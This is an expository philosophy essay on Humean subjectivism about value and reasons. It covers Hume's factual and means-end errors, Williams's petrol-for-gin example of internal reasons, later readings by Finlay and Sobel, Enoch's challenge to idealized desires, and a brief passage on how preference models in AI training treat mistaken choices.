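# Factual and instrumental error under Humean subjectivism about value

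## What is a Humean view of value, and which mistakes did Hume allow?

Humean subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for a person, or what a person has reason to do, ultimately depends on what that person desires, and that reason alone cannot show those desires to be wrong. It is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who wrote *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). One of its several versions concerns reasons for action. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) states it as the claim that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of hers, and that this desire is the source of the reason. The entry adds that scholars disagree over whether Hume held any such view. Another version concerns welfare, or what is good for someone. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* describes it as the theory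 that something is good for me to the extent that I desire it.

Humean subjectivists hold that a thing is valuable because someone wants it, which makes it hard to see how anyone can want the wrong thing. Someone who thinks that certain things are worth having whether or not anybody wants them can say that people want wrongly when they want what is worthless, but a Humean subjectivist cannot. Yet people often say that they wanted the wrong thing, as when a buyer chooses a house for its quiet street and then finds out about the railway line. Hume allowed for this sort of mistake and one other, and he traced both to false beliefs.

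What is good for a person is distinct from what the person has reason to do, and both are distinct from what it is coherent for the person to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a driver who intends to go to Memphis and so intends to stay on highway 95 North, falsely believing that it leads there. Staying on the road is coherent, because the intention fits the driver's end and belief. The driver also has a reason to stay on it if, as one version of the theory holds, reasons depend on desires and beliefs about the circumstances, but not if they depend on desires and the actual circumstances, because the road does not go to Memphis. Bernard Williams, the best-known recent defender of a view in this family, tied reasons to what a person could be moved to do by sound deliberation from existing motivations.

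Whether getting to Memphis would be good for the driver is a separate question. The driver may be going there to help a stranger, and the trip may leave the driver tired and no better off. Many things people desire seem to lie outside their own welfare, which Barrett calls the scope problem. So a Humean about reasons need not be a Humean about welfare, and errors about reasons and errors about welfare need not coincide.

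What coherence requires can also differ from what a person has reason to do when no one has a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. Lighting up fits that intention but not his strongest desire, so on a desire-based theory he ought not to intend to smoke.

### Final and instrumental desires

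A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. Hume illustrates the difference in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs health to work, which brings him money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure. He can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that the chain cannot go on for ever, and that something must be desirable on its own account, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection".

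Every link in the chain before the last is a belief about cause and effect, and any of these beliefs may be false. For example, the man's exercise might be harming his health. The last link, his hatred of pain, does not depend on a belief about what pain causes, so nobody can correct it by showing that pain has different effects.

Desires are often partly final and partly instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which calls final desires "intrinsic", gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he became convinced that he would sleep soundly either way, he would lose the second reason but keep the first. Anyone asking whether a desire rests on a mistake therefore has to ask which part of it does.

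### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume's account of error is part of a larger argument about motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he argues against the old view that reason and passion compete to control a person's conduct and that reason ought to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that "passion" in his usage covers what people now call emotions, feelings and desires.

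On Hume's account, we use reason to trace abstract relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to learn causes and effects from experience. Neither use of reason moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up an account with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, and without some such purpose the addition would not influence what the merchant does. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another does not concern a person who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason produces no impulse of its own.

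Besides his argument about what moves people to act, Hume gives another, which scholars call the representation argument. His account of error depends on it. For Hume, something is contrary to truth or reason when an idea, which serves as a copy of some object, disagrees with that object. The belief that a shop is open, for example, is contrary to truth if the shop is shut. A passion, however, copies nothing. Hume calls it "an original existence", a fact about the person that stands on its own. He writes that when he is angry, the emotion has no more reference to any other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high". Since a passion represents nothing, it cannot be false or contrary to reason, as a judgment can. A passion can therefore be contrary to reason only so far as some judgment accompanies it, and even then, Hume says, the judgment is the unreasonable thing,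 "properly speaking", and the passion is not.

The comparison with height is hard to accept because anger and desire seem to refer to something beyond themselves. Anger is usually at someone about something, and a desire for tea is plainly about tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories hold that a desire is always for some conceivable state of affairs, such as drinking a cup of tea in the near future, and that the person gets what she wanted only if this comes about.

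Many later philosophers have kept Hume's conclusion but defended it differently. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, they say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like a statement, which is true if it conforms to the world, while a desire is like a command, which the world has to change to conform to. If the tea never comes, the desire is unfulfilled but not false. Philosophers still dispute what this analogy means literally, but it supports Hume's conclusion without the odd claim that a desire is about nothing.

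A rival account of desire, defended separately by Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, would do more damage to Hume's argument. It holds that to desire something is for it to appear good. If this is right, then because appearances can mislead, a desire could misrepresent its object without any accompanying false judgment, and Hume's list of errors would be too short. David Lewis used decision theory to argue against the simpler view that desiring a thing is believing it to be good, but his argument does not apply to a view that separates the appearance of goodness from belief. A Humean subjectivist can answer that there is no prior goodness for a desire to get right or wrong, but that answer assumes the view in dispute.

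Hume did not repeat the representation argument in his later works on the passions and morals. Qu and Radcliffe, in *David Hume*, note that his *Dissertation on the Passions* of 1757 leaves out both the description of passions as distinct existences and the argument that reason and passion cannot oppose each other. The representation argument is also missing from the moral *Enquiry*, where Hume shortened and edited the theoretical arguments that had opened Book 3 of the *Treatise* and moved them to an appendix. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) suggests that he may have come to see some of them as defective in their original form. He still gave reason and taste different roles. In the appendix, reason discovers objects "as they really stand in nature", while taste produces something new by "gilding or staining" them with colours borrowed from sentiment. A Humean can therefore give up the claim about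 copies and still hold that errors of fact belong to beliefs.

### Two errors and no third

Hume concludes from the representation argument that a passion can be called unreasonable in only two senses. In the first, a passion such as hope, fear, grief or joy rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not, as when a woman grieves over a false report of her brother's death. In the second, a person acting on a passion misjudges causes and effects and so chooses means that are insufficient for the end. In all other cases, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion. Hume applies this even to someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

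In present-day terms, the grieving woman makes a *factual error*, because her passion rests on a false belief about what its object is or is like. The person with the wrong means makes a *means-end error*, because they choose something that does not serve the end they chose it for.

Hume's first formulation is about objects that do not exist, but he applies it to more than that. A few lines later he gives the example of desiring a fruit "as of an excellent relish", when the fruit is real but lacks the relish he expects. In Book 3, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he words the case more broadly to include a person who supposes some pleasure or pain to lie in an object that has no tendency to produce it, or that produces the opposite.

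When someone points out the mistake about the fruit, Hume says, "my longing ceases". Likewise, he wills certain actions only because he supposes that they will bring about what he wants, and once he discovers that they will not, they "must become indifferent" to him. He sees no struggle between reason and passion even here, because reason does not overpower the longing but removes the belief on which it depended.

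This seems too strong as a claim about psychology, since many people go on fearing a spider after they have accepted that it is harmless. But the remark also suggests a test that does not assume feelings always change with beliefs. The test is whether a desire survives once the false belief is corrected. If the desire disappears, it depended on the belief, but if it persists in someone who has really taken in the facts, it has some other source.

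Hume gives his fullest illustration in Book 3. A man sees a fruit at a distance and takes it to be pleasant and delicious, when it is in fact disagreeable. "Here is one error", writes Hume. The man then chooses unsuitable means of reaching the fruit; he might, for example, fetch a ladder that is too short. "Here is a second error", writes Hume, who adds that no third error can ever enter our reasoning about actions.

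The two errors are independent, so the man could make either one without the other. In Hume's story he makes both, and his mistake about the ladder keeps him from biting into something nasty. Correcting one of a person's mistakes therefore need not leave that person better off. If the man had a longer ladder but the same false belief about the taste, he would get what he set out to get and dislike it.

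Hume allows only two errors because, as he says just before the example, reason can influence conduct in only two ways. It can excite a passion by informing a person that a proper object of the passion exists, or it can discover connections of cause and effect and so show the person how to act on a passion. Reason can go wrong in either role, and each role has its own kind of error. This list of errors is complete only if Hume's account of what reason can do is complete, and Qu and Radcliffe report that critics such as Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard think he conceived of reason too narrowly.

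Numbering the two errors also makes them look more distinct than they are. Suppose the man ultimately wants a pleasant taste. Eating this fruit is then a means to that end, and his belief that the fruit is delicious is a belief about what eating it will cause, so the first error looks much like the second. If he instead wants this fruit for its own sake, believing it to be delicious, the two errors remain distinct. Someone watching him fetch the ladder could not tell which he ultimately desires.

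The second error is also narrow, because it covers only false beliefs about means. A man who knows which ladder to use but does not bother to fetch it has made neither of Hume's errors, and interpreters disagree over whether Hume thought such a failure was contrary to reason.

### Innocent errors, and mistakes of right

Hume uses the fruit example to attack the theory, held by certain philosophers of his time, that virtue is conformity to reason and vice is opposition to it. If they were right, Hume argues, false judgments about fruit and ladders ought to make a man wicked, because his conduct can conflict with reason only through such judgments. But nobody thinks worse of his character for them. Such errors are involuntary, and Hume says that a person who makes them is "more to be lamented than blam'd". He adds that if vice were simply false judgment, it would not matter whether the judgment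 was about an apple or a kingdom, or whether the person could have avoided it. All vices would also be equally bad, since a judgment is either true or false, with no degrees in between.

One might object that some mistakes of fact do deserve blame, such as a doctor's misreading a label because she didn't bother to look. Hume says only that these errors are "commonly" innocent. He also holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that people are to blame for an action only when it comes from a lasting passion or character trait. So he could say that we blame the doctor for her carelessness, which is such a trait, and that the false belief is only its result.

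For Hume, then, calling people mistaken does not accuse them of anything or even, strictly, imply that their conduct is unreasonable. He allows that people describe passions and actions as unreasonable when these rest on a false judgment, but he calls this "a figurative and improper way of speaking". The driver bound for Memphis is again an example. The belief that 95 North goes there is wrong. The intention to stay on the road merely follows from that belief, and since an intention is not a copy of anything, it cannot be true or false. The figure of speech is harmless in ordinary talk as long as everyone remembers that the fault lies in the belief. One can correct that belief without changing the driver's wish to see Memphis.

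Defenders of the rationalist theory could grant that a mistake of fact is innocent and still say that vice comes from a mistake of right, that is, a false belief about what is right or wrong. Hume replies that such a mistake presupposes that there already is a right and a wrong to be mistaken about. He allows that it may count as a secondary kind of immorality, but it cannot be the original source of the distinction between good and evil.

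The later appendix illustrates the contrast with Oedipus and Nero. In the Greek legend, Oedipus kills Laius without knowing that Laius is his father. Hume treats this as an innocent mistake of fact, because Oedipus was ignorant of the relation and so formed false opinions about what he was doing. The Roman emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed, made no such mistake. He knew every relation and circumstance beforehand, but revenge, fear or interest prevailed in him over the sentiments of duty and humanity. Hume says that when people detest Nero, they feel sentiments against which he had hardened himself, rather than perceiving some relation that he had overlooked.

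The comparison between Oedipus and Nero shows which cases the two errors cover. Oedipus is a good example of factual error, because he wanted to strike down a stranger and the man in front of him was his father. Had he known the truth, his motive would presumably have ceased, as the longing for the fruit did. A better-informed adviser would have nothing to tell Nero. A Humean may hate what Nero did and want others to stop people like him, but Hume's account gives no ground for telling Nero that he has made an error.

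### Inconsistency, and training on preferences

Inconsistency is not on Hume's list of errors. Suppose that a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. She may know everything about the three drinks, and she has not yet chosen a means to any end, so neither of Hume's errors applies to her. Hume's representation argument also makes it hard to add inconsistency as a third error. Passions, he says, are "compleat in themselves" and imply no reference to other passions, so they cannot contradict each other as beliefs can. When he writes about opposed passions, he describes how they act on each other. In a passage that Qu and Radcliffe discuss, he compares some pairs to an alkali and an acid, which destroy each other, and others to oil and vinegar, which mingle without ever uniting. A Humean who wants to call the woman's preferences mistaken will need an argument that Hume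 did not supply.

Hume's question has acquired a practical use, because developers of artificial intelligence now train their systems on what people say they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. To get from choices to scores they commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

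P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general rule, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility multiplied by a number β. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule has the form of the Bradley-Terry formula. Under either rule, a choice of the lower-scoring answer counts as random noise. Neither has a term for a person who chooses steadily because of a false belief, as Hume's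 man chooses the fruit, so the false belief raises the score of the wrong answer. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A reward model is a measure of what people want, and only a proxy for it, so the harder developers train a system to score well on it, the more any mistakes behind the original choices will matter.

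## Why has the person who takes petrol for gin no reason to drink it?

Hume held that the error lies in the false belief, not in the passion or the action. This leaves open whether someone who acts on a false belief has a reason for what he does. Williams (1979) raises this question in *Internal and External Reasons* with the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has.

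Queloz (2024) recounts in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that Williams wrote the paper for a series of meetings on rationality in the 1970s, and framed the first published version as a reply to Martin Hollis on how desire relates to reason. Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the person has some motive that the action would serve, whereas on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams discusses the man who takes petrol for gin while working out what an internal reason is, before he rejects external reasons.

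### The sub-Humean model

On the simplest account of internal reasons, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will serve one of his desires. On a variant, he has a reason if and only if he *believes* that doing it will serve one of his desires. Williams calls this the "sub-Humean model", because people sometimes ascribe it to Hume, whose own views were more complex.

The two forms usually agree, because people are usually right about what they are drinking, but they disagree when the man mistakes petrol for gin. Drinking the petrol will not satisfy his desire for gin, so on the first form he has no reason to drink it. He believes that it will, so on the second form he has a reason. If he mistook gin for petrol instead, he would have a reason to drink it on the first form but not on the second.

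In ordinary speech, we would say that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, and Williams finds it "just very odd" to say that he has one. But if he drinks it and someone asks why, the answer is that he wanted gin and thought that this was gin. We would give the same answer if the bottle had contained gin, so the explanation has the same form whether his belief is true or false. Reasons are things that people sometimes act for, so they must figure in correct explanations of what people do. One might therefore decide to overrule ordinary speech and say that he has a reason to drink it.

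A theory Donald Davidson proposed in 1963, influential at the time, also suggested that the drinker has a reason to drink. Davidson held that a person's reason for an action is the pair of desire and belief that causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he took such reasons to justify an action as well as to explain it. The drinker has such a pair, since he wants gin and believes the petrol is gin.

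Williams thinks it would be a mistake to overrule ordinary speech and say that the man has a reason to drink, because this would imply that internal reasons concern only the explanation of people's actions, not their rationality. A man should be able to conclude by deliberating whatever others can correctly say about his reasons. When he wonders whether to drink, he is not asking what would explain his drinking. If he sniffed the glass and recognised the smell, he would say that he had been wrong to think he had a reason.

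Many philosophers would now avoid the difficulty by distinguishing two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, and a motivating reason explains why someone did it. The drinker then has a motivating reason but no normative one. Williams did not want to separate the two so cleanly, because he thought that if a consideration counts in favour of a person's doing something, it must be possible for the person to do it for that reason.

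### Two ways for a false belief to remove a reason

Williams replaces the sub-Humean model with four propositions about internal reasons. He calls everything that can move a person their subjective motivational set, or S. Proposition (i), which is true almost by definition, is that a claim about an internal reason is false if S lacks an appropriate element. A man who has no interest in gin, or in anything that drinking it would bring him, has no internal reason to drink it.

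Proposition (ii), which Williams draws from the petrol case, is that an element D of S gives a person no reason for an action if D exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the action is relevant to satisfying D. If D is the man's desire to drink what is in this bottle, he has it only because he believes that the bottle contains gin, so the first condition applies. If D is his desire to drink gin, it does not depend on a false belief, since he would still want gin if he learned that the bottle contained petrol. But he is wrong to think that drinking this will satisfy that desire, so the second condition applies.

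The two halves resemble Hume's two errors, wanting a fruit that doesn't taste as good as expected and choosing a ladder that is too short. But the man makes only one mistake, about what is in the bottle. Whether this is a factual error or a means-end error depends on which of his desires we consider.

Some cases fall only under the first half of the proposition, so the second half alone would not be enough. Suppose a woman wants to please her neighbour because she believes he found her lost dog, when somebody else found it. She wants this for its own sake, and she is right that a cake would please him. Her desire fails to give her a reason to bake one only because it rests on a false belief about the dog. The second half would apply if she really wanted to please whoever found the dog, but she may never have thought of it that way.

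Williams claims that the man has no reason at all to drink the petrol, which is a stronger claim than that he ought not to drink it. People can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to do it. For example, someone who wants a gin but has to drive home has a reason to drink it and a better reason not to.

He can have no reason to drink the petrol without having a reason *not* to drink it. A reason not to drink it would have to come from something else in his subjective motivational set, such as a wish not to be poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) argues that he does have such a reason, because he would be motivated not to drink if he realised it was petrol, and he could reach this motivation by sound deliberation from his existing ones. This argument needs more than Williams officially claimed because, as the entry points out, he gave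 only a necessary condition for having a reason. If no sound deliberation could lead a person to an action, the person has no reason for it, but the fact that some could does not prove that the person has one. The entry adds that Williams seems to have believed something stronger, since he wrote in 1985 that "desiring to do something is of course a reason for doing it".

### Reasons that people do not know they have

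Proposition (iii) is that people can be wrong about their own internal reasons. A person may believe he has a reason when he does not, as the drinker does, or he may have a reason without knowing it.

The second kind of mistake can come from not knowing a fact. Suppose a full bottle of gin stands in the cupboard behind the man. It seems natural to say that he has a reason to open the cupboard, though he does not know it. But Williams adds that the unknown fact must have a "fairly close and immediate" bearing on what the person does. Otherwise we should say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew the fact. Suppose instead that a distiller three streets away would give a bottle to anyone who asked. It would be strange to say that the man has a reason to knock on this stranger's door.

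Williams does not say exactly which unknown facts give a person a reason to act. He suggests only that the answer must be connected with when the person's ignorance helps to explain what he actually does. The man reaches for the wrong bottle partly because he does not know about the one in the cupboard, but his ignorance about the distiller does not help to explain what he does.

This restriction applies to facts a person is missing, and Williams places no such restriction on false beliefs. Under proposition (ii), a desire that depends on a false belief gives no reason, even if the truth is hard to discover. A Humean who follows Williams can therefore go further in correcting desires based on false beliefs than in telling people about opportunities they have overlooked.

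The other source is ignorance of something in one's own S. An element that a person is unaware of gives him a reason for an action only if it helps to form a question he might ask in deliberating, and the action could be the answer. Unconscious wishes may well fail this test. Suppose a man keeps buying clocks because of some buried feeling about his father. The feeling may explain why he buys them, but if clocks have only a symbolic connection to it, it gives him no reason to buy another.

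### Mistaken but coherent

Like the driver on the wrong road to Memphis, the drinker is mistaken but not incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names two theories that disagree about such cases. On the *Subjective Desire-Based Theory*, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole, given what they believe about their circumstances. On the *Objective Desire-Based Theory*, their reasons depend instead on their actual circumstances. If the man most wants a gin and tonic, he has reason to drink the petrol on the subjective theory but no reason on the objective one.

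Some invented numbers show how far apart the two theories can be. Let a gin and tonic be worth +10 to the man by the measure of his own desires, drinking nothing 0, and drinking petrol −500. He is 99 per cent confident that the bottle contains gin. The expected value of drinking, given his beliefs, is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 9.9 − 5 = +4.9.

This is more than 0, so on the subjective theory he has reason to drink. The actual value of drinking is −500, so on the objective theory he has strong reason to abstain. Both results use the same desires, and he has calculated correctly, so they differ only because he is wrong about what is in the bottle.

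If drinking gin is worth 10 to the man, drinking petrol −500 and abstaining 0, then drinking looks better than abstaining only when 10p > 500(1 − p), where p is the probability he gives to the bottle containing gin. He must therefore be more than 500/510, or about 98 per cent, sure. At 95 per cent, the expected value of drinking is −15.5, so he has reason not to drink even on the subjective theory, although most people would call him confident.

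On the subjective theory, the man can also have more reason to be cautious when his confidence is above that threshold. Suppose that he could sniff the bottle first, without losing anything of value, and that this would tell him whether it held gin or petrol. He would drink if it was gin and abstain if it was petrol, so if he is 99 per cent confident that it is gin, the expected value of sniffing first is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9. That is 5 more than the value of drinking straight away, so given his own beliefs and desires, he has more reason to sniff first. But if he is completely certain that it is gin, both courses have an expected value of 10, and on the subjective theory he has no reason to check.

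Some theories fall between these two. The encyclopedia notes that a person's reasons might depend on the available evidence, either their own or that of whoever is judging the case. A man might be equally confident about a sealed bottle from a shop and an unmarked one from a garage shelf, but have much better evidence about the first. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, makes a related distinction between reasons and rationality. For him, being rational means reasoning well from what one knows or could fairly be expected to find out. He holds that reasons do not depend on information in this way, since people who learn something new say that they had a reason all along and could not have suspected it. So a man whose shop-bought gin turns out to be petrol may have been rational to pour it, though he had no reason to drink it.

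Williams's view is close to the objective theory but not the same. The encyclopedia defines the objective theory as one that takes people's present intrinsic desires as they are and corrects only their beliefs about their circumstances. On that theory, the woman with the lost dog would have a reason to bake the cake, because doing so would satisfy one of her present intrinsic desires, whereas under proposition (ii) she would have no reason to bake it.

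### What deliberation can add and remove

Proposition (iv) is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. Williams has a broad view of deliberation. For him, a clear example of practical reasoning is concluding that one has reason to do something because it would be the cheapest, easiest or most pleasant way of getting what one wants. Other elements of S help to decide between the ways. He does not count merely finding out that one thing will cause another as practical reasoning. People also deliberate when they arrange their time to fit in two things they want, or ask which of two irreconcilable things matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would make it entertaining. If she settles on dinner with friends, the dinner is the entertainment rather than a cause of it.

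Williams also includes much more in S than desires in the everyday sense. It can contain loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation and projects, none of which has to be selfish. S can change as a person deliberates. He may discover that a belief is false and realise that he has no reason to do what he was planning. He may also lose a desire when he imagines its object more fully, or gain a new one through imagination.

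A failure of imagination goes beyond Hume's two errors. Suppose a man wants to move to a remote island. He knows that it gets dark by four in winter and that the ferry often fails to run, so nobody can point to a false belief about the place. Then a friend gets him to picture a week there in January, and he no longer wants to go. Williams would say the man had been wrong to think he had a reason to move. A Humean could count this as a factual error by saying that someone with only a thin idea of island life has a false belief about what it is like. But then it is hard to say when anybody has the facts right, because people can always imagine a thing in more detail.

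Williams accepts that his account has no sharp limits, since there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and ...", and he thinks a good theory should preserve this unclarity. If it is uncertain whether sound deliberation could lead a person to want something, it is just as uncertain whether the person has a reason to pursue it. He thinks this uncertainty is a problem only for those who believe in external reasons, because they want to call people irrational for ignoring such reasons and so have to say precisely what the irrationality is.

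Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, replies that the view has definite content only if it rules out some ways of developing one's desires as unsound, and he points out that its supporters disagree about which. For Gilbert Harman, sound deliberation means making one's existing beliefs and desires as unified and coherent as possible. Williams instead requires extensive use of the imagination and freedom from relevant ignorance. Michael Smith adds coherence to Williams's requirements but drops imagination. These differences affect the man who wants to move to the island, since only Williams requires him to imagine January there.

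The drinker's beliefs and desires already fit together, and making them more coherent would not stop him from drinking. Coherence alone therefore cannot explain why he has no reason to drink. That conclusion depends on a fact he does not know, that the liquid is petrol. Lillehammer doubts whether anyone can set standards for this kind of correction without appealing to something other than the person's desires.

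### Has the paper been misread?

Williams admitted in a later essay that something about his view, or the way he had put it, "easily leads to misunderstanding". Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, contends that nearly everyone has misunderstood Williams's argument against external reasons, and he finds a clue to the right reading in the petrol case.

On the usual reading, the argument has three steps. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could motivate him to do so. The belief could motivate him only if something in his S could produce that motivation. An external reason is one for which his S contains nothing that could do this, so there are no external reasons.

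Finlay shows that two of the terms in Williams's argument are ambiguous. "Could motivate" may refer to what would move the person if he were ideally rational, or if he deliberated soundly. S may contain only desires and similar states, or every disposition a person has to be moved by anything. Combining these readings gives four versions of the argument, and critics have found serious faults in all of them. If S contains only desires and similar states, Williams needs a Humean theory of rationality or of motivation that his opponents reject. If S contains every disposition, he seems to assume what he is trying to prove.

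Finlay suggests that Williams was instead making a claim about what it means to call something a reason. On this reading, Williams began from Davidson's idea that a reason is a kind of explanation. He revised it because the man's desire and belief explain why he drinks the petrol, although he has no reason to. On the revised view, a reason for someone to act is an explanation of why he *would* be motivated to act if he deliberated soundly. The fact that a glass contains gin can be a reason to drink from it, because it can explain why a man who likes gin and has his facts right would drink. There is no such explanation for drinking the petrol, because the man would not want to drink it if he had his facts right. An external reason would have to explain what a person would do after sound deliberation without drawing on anything in his S, and Williams thinks that no explanation of a person's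 action could do that.

This reading makes sense of some otherwise puzzling remarks. If a reason has to be something that could explain an action to the person himself, one can see why Williams excludes facts that are too remote and some unconscious wishes, even though such wishes can move people. One objection to the reading is that Williams once wrote that John McDowell, one of his critics, had set out his main argument, and McDowell's version has been taken for the standard one. Finlay answers that McDowell's wording is vague and mostly follows Williams's own. He does not claim that the argument succeeds on his reading. He thinks its weakest point is the claim about meaning, since a reason might explain why an action would be good rather than why anyone would perform it.

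Finlay and Queloz differ on how motivations enter deliberation. For Finlay, people sometimes treat their motivations as evidence of what they would do if they deliberated soundly. Queloz argues that deliberation can express a person's motivations without mentioning them. He compares them to the eyes, which a person needs to see but which do not appear in the visual field. Queloz's view fits the man with the bottle, who presumably thinks "that's gin" and not "I have a desire for gin". It also fits how a friend would stop him, by telling him that it was petrol, without needing to mention his desires.

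### Subjectivism without the tie to motivation

Sobel agrees with Williams that a person's reasons come from his existing motivations, a view Sobel calls subjectivism. He rejects Williams's further claim, internalism, that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from those motivations.

His first argument is that Williams's remarks about explanation do not support internalism. If they mean only that a reason must be able to explain the person's action in some possible situation, they would exclude very little, because even a woman with no interest in counting blades of grass could acquire one through brain surgery. If they mean that a reason must be able to explain what the person does after deliberating soundly from their actual motivations, the requirement is internalism itself and cannot be an argument for it. Someone who accepts Finlay's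 reading could grant this and reply that Williams was analysing what a reason is, but the analysis would still need a defence.

Sobel's second argument is that internalism is false because becoming well informed can change what a person has reason to do. Like Smith and the philosopher Peter Railton, he thinks we should ask what a fully informed version of the person would *advise* the actual person to do, not what the informed version would be moved to do himself. This makes little difference in the petrol case, since the informed man would refuse the glass and tell his uninformed self to refuse it too. But suppose there is a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want to try again. Someone who knew the taste would advise his uninformed self to try it. Yet thinking about the taste itself could never motivate him, because he does not know what it is like until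 he has tried it, and by then he no longer wants it. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if a person loses it by becoming fully informed, and he suspects such reasons are common.

A defender of Williams could reply that the person does have something to act on, because a friend can tell him that he would be glad to have tried it. For Sobel's example to work, the reason has to be the taste itself, not the friend's report. Williams later came closer to Sobel's view. In 2001, as Queloz notes, he compared the internalist's attitude to that of an imaginative and informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you".

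Even if internalism were true, it would not establish Humean subjectivism. Sobel draws an analogy with Groundhog Day in America. If the groundhogs go back into their holes on 2 February, people say there will be six more weeks of winter, but nobody thinks the groundhogs make the winter last. Similarly, what a person would want after sound deliberation might be a reliable sign of his reasons without being what makes them reasons. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant rather than Hume, also accepts that reasons must be capable of motivating rational people.

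The petrol case does not settle this dispute, because someone who thinks a good drink is worth having whether or not anyone wants it can also say that the man has no reason to drink petrol. The two views disagree about the gin in the cupboard. A Humean subjectivist has to say that the man has a reason to drink the gin because he wants it, and that he would have none if he wanted neither the gin nor anything it would bring him.

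## If wanting makes things valuable, why should a false belief count against a want?

Williams does not count a desire that exists only because of a false belief, and most Humean subjectivists agree. This gives the right answer about the petrol, but it needs a defence. If things are valuable because people want them, it is not obvious why the wants a woman has because she is misinformed should count for less than her others.

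David Enoch raised this challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He uses "idealize" to mean tying a person's good or reasons to what they would want under better conditions, usually with more information, instead of to what they actually want. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and answers it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

### Enoch's watch

Someone who tells the time by a watch has good reason to keep the battery charged, because the time does not depend on the watch and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. Enoch then imagines that whatever the watch shows is the time. There would now be no reason of this sort to charge the battery. A slow watch could not be wrong, since "that this is the reading would make it right".

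Someone who thinks that a drink is worth having whether or not anyone wants it can say that false beliefs make desires track its value less accurately. A subjectivist thinks the drink has value because someone wants it, so there seems to be no independent value for a corrected desire to track better. Jian (2020) reports in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire* that Derek Parfit made a similar complaint. Parfit thought it inconsistent to favour desires that take account of a liquid's toxicity while denying that its toxicity gives anyone a reason not to want it.

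Subjectivists could avoid the problem by letting all actual desires count, but this gives implausible results. The man would have a reason to drink the petrol. Sobel adds the case of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want to, but would love it. If only actual desires count, it is hard to say that eating some would do this person any good. Enoch therefore thinks subjectivists must choose between a version of their view that gets cases wrong and one they cannot justify.

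### What could justify looking to informed desires?

Enoch considers four justifications and rejects three. One is that informed desires are more likely to be right. This is the reason for charging the battery, and only people who think there is an independent truth to be right about can give it.

Another reason to idealize is that it gives plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but says it is not enough, because many different theories could be made to yield the same results. He also thinks subjectivists begin with a concern for actual people. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what that person does, and Peter Railton wanted a person's good to be something that could engage them. When actual desires give the wrong results, subjectivists switch to desires the person may not have, and Enoch calls this switch ad hoc. He allows that if their starting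 point did not favour actual desires, better results would be reason enough to idealize.

Sobel is more convincing here. Williams required only that a reason be *capable* of motivating someone, because he wanted to allow that people can fail to be moved by reasons they have. As for Railton's concern, people who would love butter pecan ice cream if they tried it are not alienated from it merely because they do not want it yet. Visitors who ask locals where to eat do not find the resulting desires threatening or strange. People do feel alienated from some of their actual desires, so counting every actual desire is a poor way to keep a person's good connected to the person.

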